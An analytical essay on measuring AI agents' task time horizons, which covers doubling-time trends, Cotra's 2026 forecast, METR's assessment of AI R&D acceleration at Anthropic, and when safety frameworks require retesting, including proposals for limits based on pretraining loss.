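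Impossible tasks could have a much larger effect than one might expect. METR makes sure that its tasks are possible, but researchers can't do this before they delegate a job, and may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If a share u of tasks is impossible at every length, an agent's observed success rate is

observed success = (1 − u) × p(t)

where p(t) is its success rate on the possible tasks. With 10% impossible tasks, the agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With 20%, it would have to complete all of them. The table shows how much shorter the measured horizons become if p(t) follows METR's logistic curve with a typical slope of 0.6.

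| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon looks shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon looks shorter by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone would explain almost the whole gap at OpenAI. That share seems high for jobs that take a person a few minutes, but 5% or 10% doesn't. The effect would be the same if a classifier marked some successes as failures or a researcher cancelled a job for unrelated reasons. The comparison at 80% is therefore fragile, and one at 50% would be much more reliable.

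Human programmers would also fall short on this measure. The maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of the human code they reviewed, so by that standard the programmers had no 80% horizon.

Another possible explanation, not among the three objections, is that METR and OpenAI may base their task times on people who know the code to different degrees. METR's times come mostly from contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors between 1 and 3.6 hours. That would reduce the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

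Modest versions of these explanations can account for most of the gap. If the conversion doubles the true horizon, contractors take five times as long as insiders, and 10% of tasks are impossible, which adds a factor of 2.2, the combined factor is 2 × 5 × 2.2, or 22. That would leave a factor of only 1.5 for any real weakness of agents on messy work. The ratio of 33 is therefore poor evidence that METR's tasks predict real performance badly, although the true values could easily be different and this calculation doesn't show that the tasks predict it well.

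Naam's argument about how people use the numbers is stronger. Real jobs include impossible requests and missing context, so a manager at OpenAI who read a converted horizon of 6.6 hours as the length of job to hand over to an agent would be disappointed, whatever the reason for the gap.

He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts and converted benchmarks did. A constant share of impossible tasks or a fixed ratio between contractors' and insiders' times can't explain this, since neither would change the growth rate. The share of impossible tasks may be rising, which could happen if researchers make more ambitious requests as agents improve. Otherwise, either the conversion exaggerates recent progress or agents are becoming reliable more slowly on this work than on benchmarks.

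OpenAI could help separate these explanations by publishing success rates for very short tasks. An agent that can do hours of work should complete almost every feasible task that takes a person one minute. If it succeeds on only 85% of all one-minute tasks, the other 15% roughly measures how often requests are impossible, outcomes are misjudged or people intervene unnecessarily. Tracking that figure monthly would show whether researchers' requests had changed or agents' reliability had stalled.

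## Following the trend and deciding when to measure again

A time horizon describes one agent as it was on the date of the test. Someone deciding what to let agents do next year also needs to know how fast the longest horizons are growing and how soon today's result will be too old to rely on.

### Fitting the line

METR bases its trend on models that had the longest horizon when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fits a straight line. With y for log₂ of the horizon, d for the release date, and bars for averages, the usual formula for the slope of such a line is

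slope = Σ (d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (d − d̄)²

The slope is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time in days is 1 divided by the slope. METR measured five models on both its original and its enlarged suite, and the results show how sensitive the doubling time is.

| Model | Release | Horizon on original suite | Horizon on enlarged suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
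| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

A line through the four models from 2025 gives nearly the same doubling time on both suites, 124 days on the original and 120 on the enlarged one. With GPT-4 included, the figures are 180 and 151 days. GPT-4 has this much influence because it came out almost two years before the others, and the formula gives more weight to distant dates. A new estimate for a model from 2023 can therefore change the apparent speed of progress without any new model coming out.

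### Why the doubling time keeps changing

METR reported a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months in November 2026. Several estimates published in between cover different tasks and periods.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the models before 2023 |
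| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Down the first column, only the starting date changes and the tasks stay the same. The doubling time falls by almost half, which is the best evidence in these figures that progress really sped up. Across each of the lower two rows, the period stays the same and the doubling time falls by about a fifth, mainly because of the new tasks, though the two columns also use slightly different models. On a logarithmic scale, the later start accounts for about three quarters of the drop from 196 days to 89, and the change of task suite accounts for the rest.

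The estimate of 131 days is inside the original suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but that doesn't show the difference is due to chance. METR points out that its intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

Later starting dates have a weakness too, because an analyst who starts the line where the chart appears to bend will tend to exaggerate the bend, with few models left to correct the mistake. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's figure on the same suite for 2024 and 2025 together was 109 days, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year. Models released in between and the choice of how to divide the period could both contribute to the difference.

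The 3.6-month doubling time in Kinniment and colleagues' update is about 110 days, which is much shorter than seven months but longer than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024. It therefore doesn't show that horizons grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before. Testing that would require running the same models on the old and new tasks, fitting both trends over the same period, and then checking whether a line with a bend predicts later models better than a straight one. Errors in the human times are a less likely cause of the changes, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

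### Other curves

Fitting an exponential trend is also a choice. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

The best time horizon has grown faster than linearly. It took about six years to rise from a few seconds with GPT-2 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rose by another hour within two months with o3.

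A hyperbolic trend speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date T:

h = A / (T − d)

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the current one takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 7.2 months. Growth can be faster than exponential without accelerating that much. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would grow 14-fold in the first year, compared with tenfold at a constant 3.6 months. One year of measurements as noisy as METR's could hardly distinguish the two. METR's comparison also stops in March 2025, before the release of most of the models that made the recent trend steeper.

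A logistic trend starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. METR rejects it because there has been no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can give very different ceilings when the curve is fitted only to its early part. That instability is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out. When a logistic trend has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% either side of the estimate, so a ceiling at ten times today's horizon could exist unnoticed.

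If much of the recent growth came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which is plausible, growth should slow once that training takes up a large share of companies' computing power. AI that speeds up AI research would counteract this slowdown.

### How quickly a result ages

If the best horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it is longer than the old result by a factor of

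2^(t/D)

| Age of the result | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |

If the best agent in June had a four-hour horizon, the best agent in December should have a horizon of about 13 hours at the fastest of these rates and about seven hours at the slowest. By the same formula, an evaluator who wants to keep the published figure from falling behind by more than a factor of 1.5 has to measure again every four months if horizons double every seven months, and every two months if they double every 3.6 months.

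These factors apply to the best available agent. An agent's horizon stays the same if its model and scaffold don't change. A company that has tested one agent for one job doesn't need to test it again just because a competitor has released a better one.

Published results are also out of date by the time they appear. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, a delay that puts a result less than 10% behind the trend even at the fastest growth rate. Gaps in coverage matter more. In August 2026, the newest entry on METR's page dated from 8 May, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon. METR warns against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

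### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. She said the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be more than 100 hours.

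The forecast assumed steady exponential growth, so its result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. It started from five hours on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which was 402 days before the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 7 months | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 42 hours |
| 3.6 months | 63 hours |
| 89 days | 114 hours |

METR published the doubling times of 131 and 89 days two weeks after Cotra's forecast. Using either one would have put the prediction above her 80th percentile. Her forecast was too low because it relied on a long baseline that included years of slower growth. She had doubts about that baseline, but her range was too narrow to reflect them.

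The measurement alone supports Cotra's revision less strongly than it seems to. Going from 12 hours in February to just 24 by December would require growth to slow to one doubling in 11 months. But the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and reaching 24 hours from there would require a doubling every five months, which is unremarkable. Cotra also relied on other evidence, such as the long tasks and well-specified projects that agents had already completed. Her new guess of 100 hours implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months, very close to what METR reported in November. METR's original tasks can't show whether the forecast is right, because they can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

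Extrapolations have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

Cotra also doubts that "time horizon" will keep its meaning for tasks that take several weeks. A month-long project divides into parts much more easily than a one-hour debugging job, and projects that take years nearly always should be divided. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others carrying out the parts, so the measured horizon could rise sharply with little further improvement in the model.

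Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A job that takes one person a year and a well-organised team three weeks would count as a three-week task. The trend would have to start again in the new unit.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

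Public models show only part of the trend, because companies use stronger models internally before releasing them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data. The list Mowshowitz quotes includes training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

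The main finding was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on AECI, the company's internal version of Epoch's index. METR put the plausible range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz presents this as a confidence interval, while *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the range of values that wouldn't surprise METR. If the second description is right, the range reflects a judgement about all the evidence rather than the sampling error of a fitted line.

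METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and all of them moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research into 2027.

Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and to disclose which kinds of important evidence were missing. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

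The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The AECI trend is public, so outsiders can argue about the doubling itself. But according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are not public. Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks isn't public either. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the parts that matter most for whether the acceleration will continue.

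AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra uses a simple model to show that if AI caused this, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Capability growth comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If methods contribute between half and two thirds of the growth and everything else stays the same, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

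Better methods also require experiments, which AI can't speed up without more computers. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the required improvement, so a 2- to 3-fold improvement takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is consistent with this estimate. However, people are poor judges of their own speed, and the equal weighting of labour and experiments is only an assumption.

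The finding matches the time horizons less closely than it might seem to. The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is also roughly a doubling of speed, but METR compared Anthropic's past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already doubling every three or four months. Doubling the speed again would have cut that to about two months. One explanation is that Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A jump and a faster rate look alike for a few months, but after a jump, horizons continue to double at the old rate.

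### What should prompt a new measurement

Evaluators should test each new model before the developer uses it widely inside the company, not just before release. A better scaffold or a larger token budget can matter as much as a new model, so a model that has already passed its tests may need testing again. AISI's best cybersecurity time horizons rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the same models could use more tokens. An evaluator who tested a model at 2.5 million tokens should test it again once users can afford 50 million.

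Time alone is a reason to measure again because small improvements in prompts and tools add up, even when no single one seems important. Another reason is an incident in which an agent does something in use that its evaluation implied it couldn't do. In that case the evaluation was wrong, and the evaluator should find out why before running the same tests again.

Not every check needs a thousand runs, but a small one can miss all but large improvements. Suppose an evaluator runs the old and new agents once each on 30 tasks near the old agent's horizon. With a typical slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon raises the success rate from 50% to 65%, which is only slightly more than the typical error in the measured difference. Quadrupling it raises the success rate to 77%, which would usually be enough to detect. At the current rate, the best agents take about seven months to achieve a fourfold increase.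 A series of small checks that find no improvement therefore doesn't show that nothing has changed.

Developers' safety frameworks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require new measurements on some of these occasions. In the table, "effective compute" means training compute adjusted for improvements in methods.

| Document | When to test again | Allowance for later gains |
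| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | Informal forecasts of how much results could improve before the next full test |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | For new frontier models, major internal agents, and significant changes in how it deploys a model | Treats each result as a lower bound, with no fixed margin |
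| Google's framework of May 2024 | After a sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Warning tests set to trigger early enough to leave a buffer |
| EU code of July 2025 | When capabilities, tools, inference compute or use change materially, or after a serious incident; a report at least every six months on a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | A safety margin that covers improvements after the assessment and weak elicitation |

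Anthropic and Google have since revised their documents, but the fixed numbers in the early versions illustrate the problem with scheduling measurements by the calendar. When time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. They now grow by a factor of 3.2 in the same period. If the rule instead required a new measurement after a set number of doublings, measurements would become more frequent as progress sped up.

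None of these margins is a single number that an evaluator could apply to a time horizon, but one can calculate what such a margin would have to be. Let H be the horizon at which a developer would need stronger safeguards, t the time until the next test, and e the factor by which better elicitation might raise the result. The warning level is then

H / (e × 2^(t/D))

If H is 40 hours, e is 2, and horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer that tests every six months has to act when the measured horizon reaches 6.3 hours, while one that tests every two months can wait until 13.6 hours. The factor for growth between tests covers successors that the company might build and use before the next test. A developer that tests every new model needs only e, though AISI's results suggest that e can be as large as 7 on some tasks. Because the measurement also has error, a cautious developer would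 compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the warning level.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 also contains the threshold for a doubled rate of progress. According to Cotra, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, but AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. METR's central estimate is at the threshold and its range extends well to both sides, so the conclusion depends on whether Anthropic has to show that it has met the threshold or that it hasn't. Testing a single model could not settle whether the rate has doubled, because measuring a rate requires comparable results over many months.

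### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a scale for pacing AI development that doesn't require any tasks. Companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss and commit not to cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

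Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

People often report loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Loss improves smoothly, requires no timed human attempts, and has no pass mark that an agent could reach by cheating. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they could get a warning before there is an agent to test.

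Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete pacing scheme would have to make up for its drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two agents built on the same pretrained model have the same loss, even if one has a ten-minute horizon and months of further training, a better scaffold and a larger budget have given the other a ten-hour one. A limit on loss would therefore miss most of the changes that call for retesting an agent.

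Measures of how a company does its research could fill part of that gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company allocates its computing power. All three can change between model releases. A sharp rise in the share of research that agents lead would be a reason to test those agents again, even if the company had not trained a new model.
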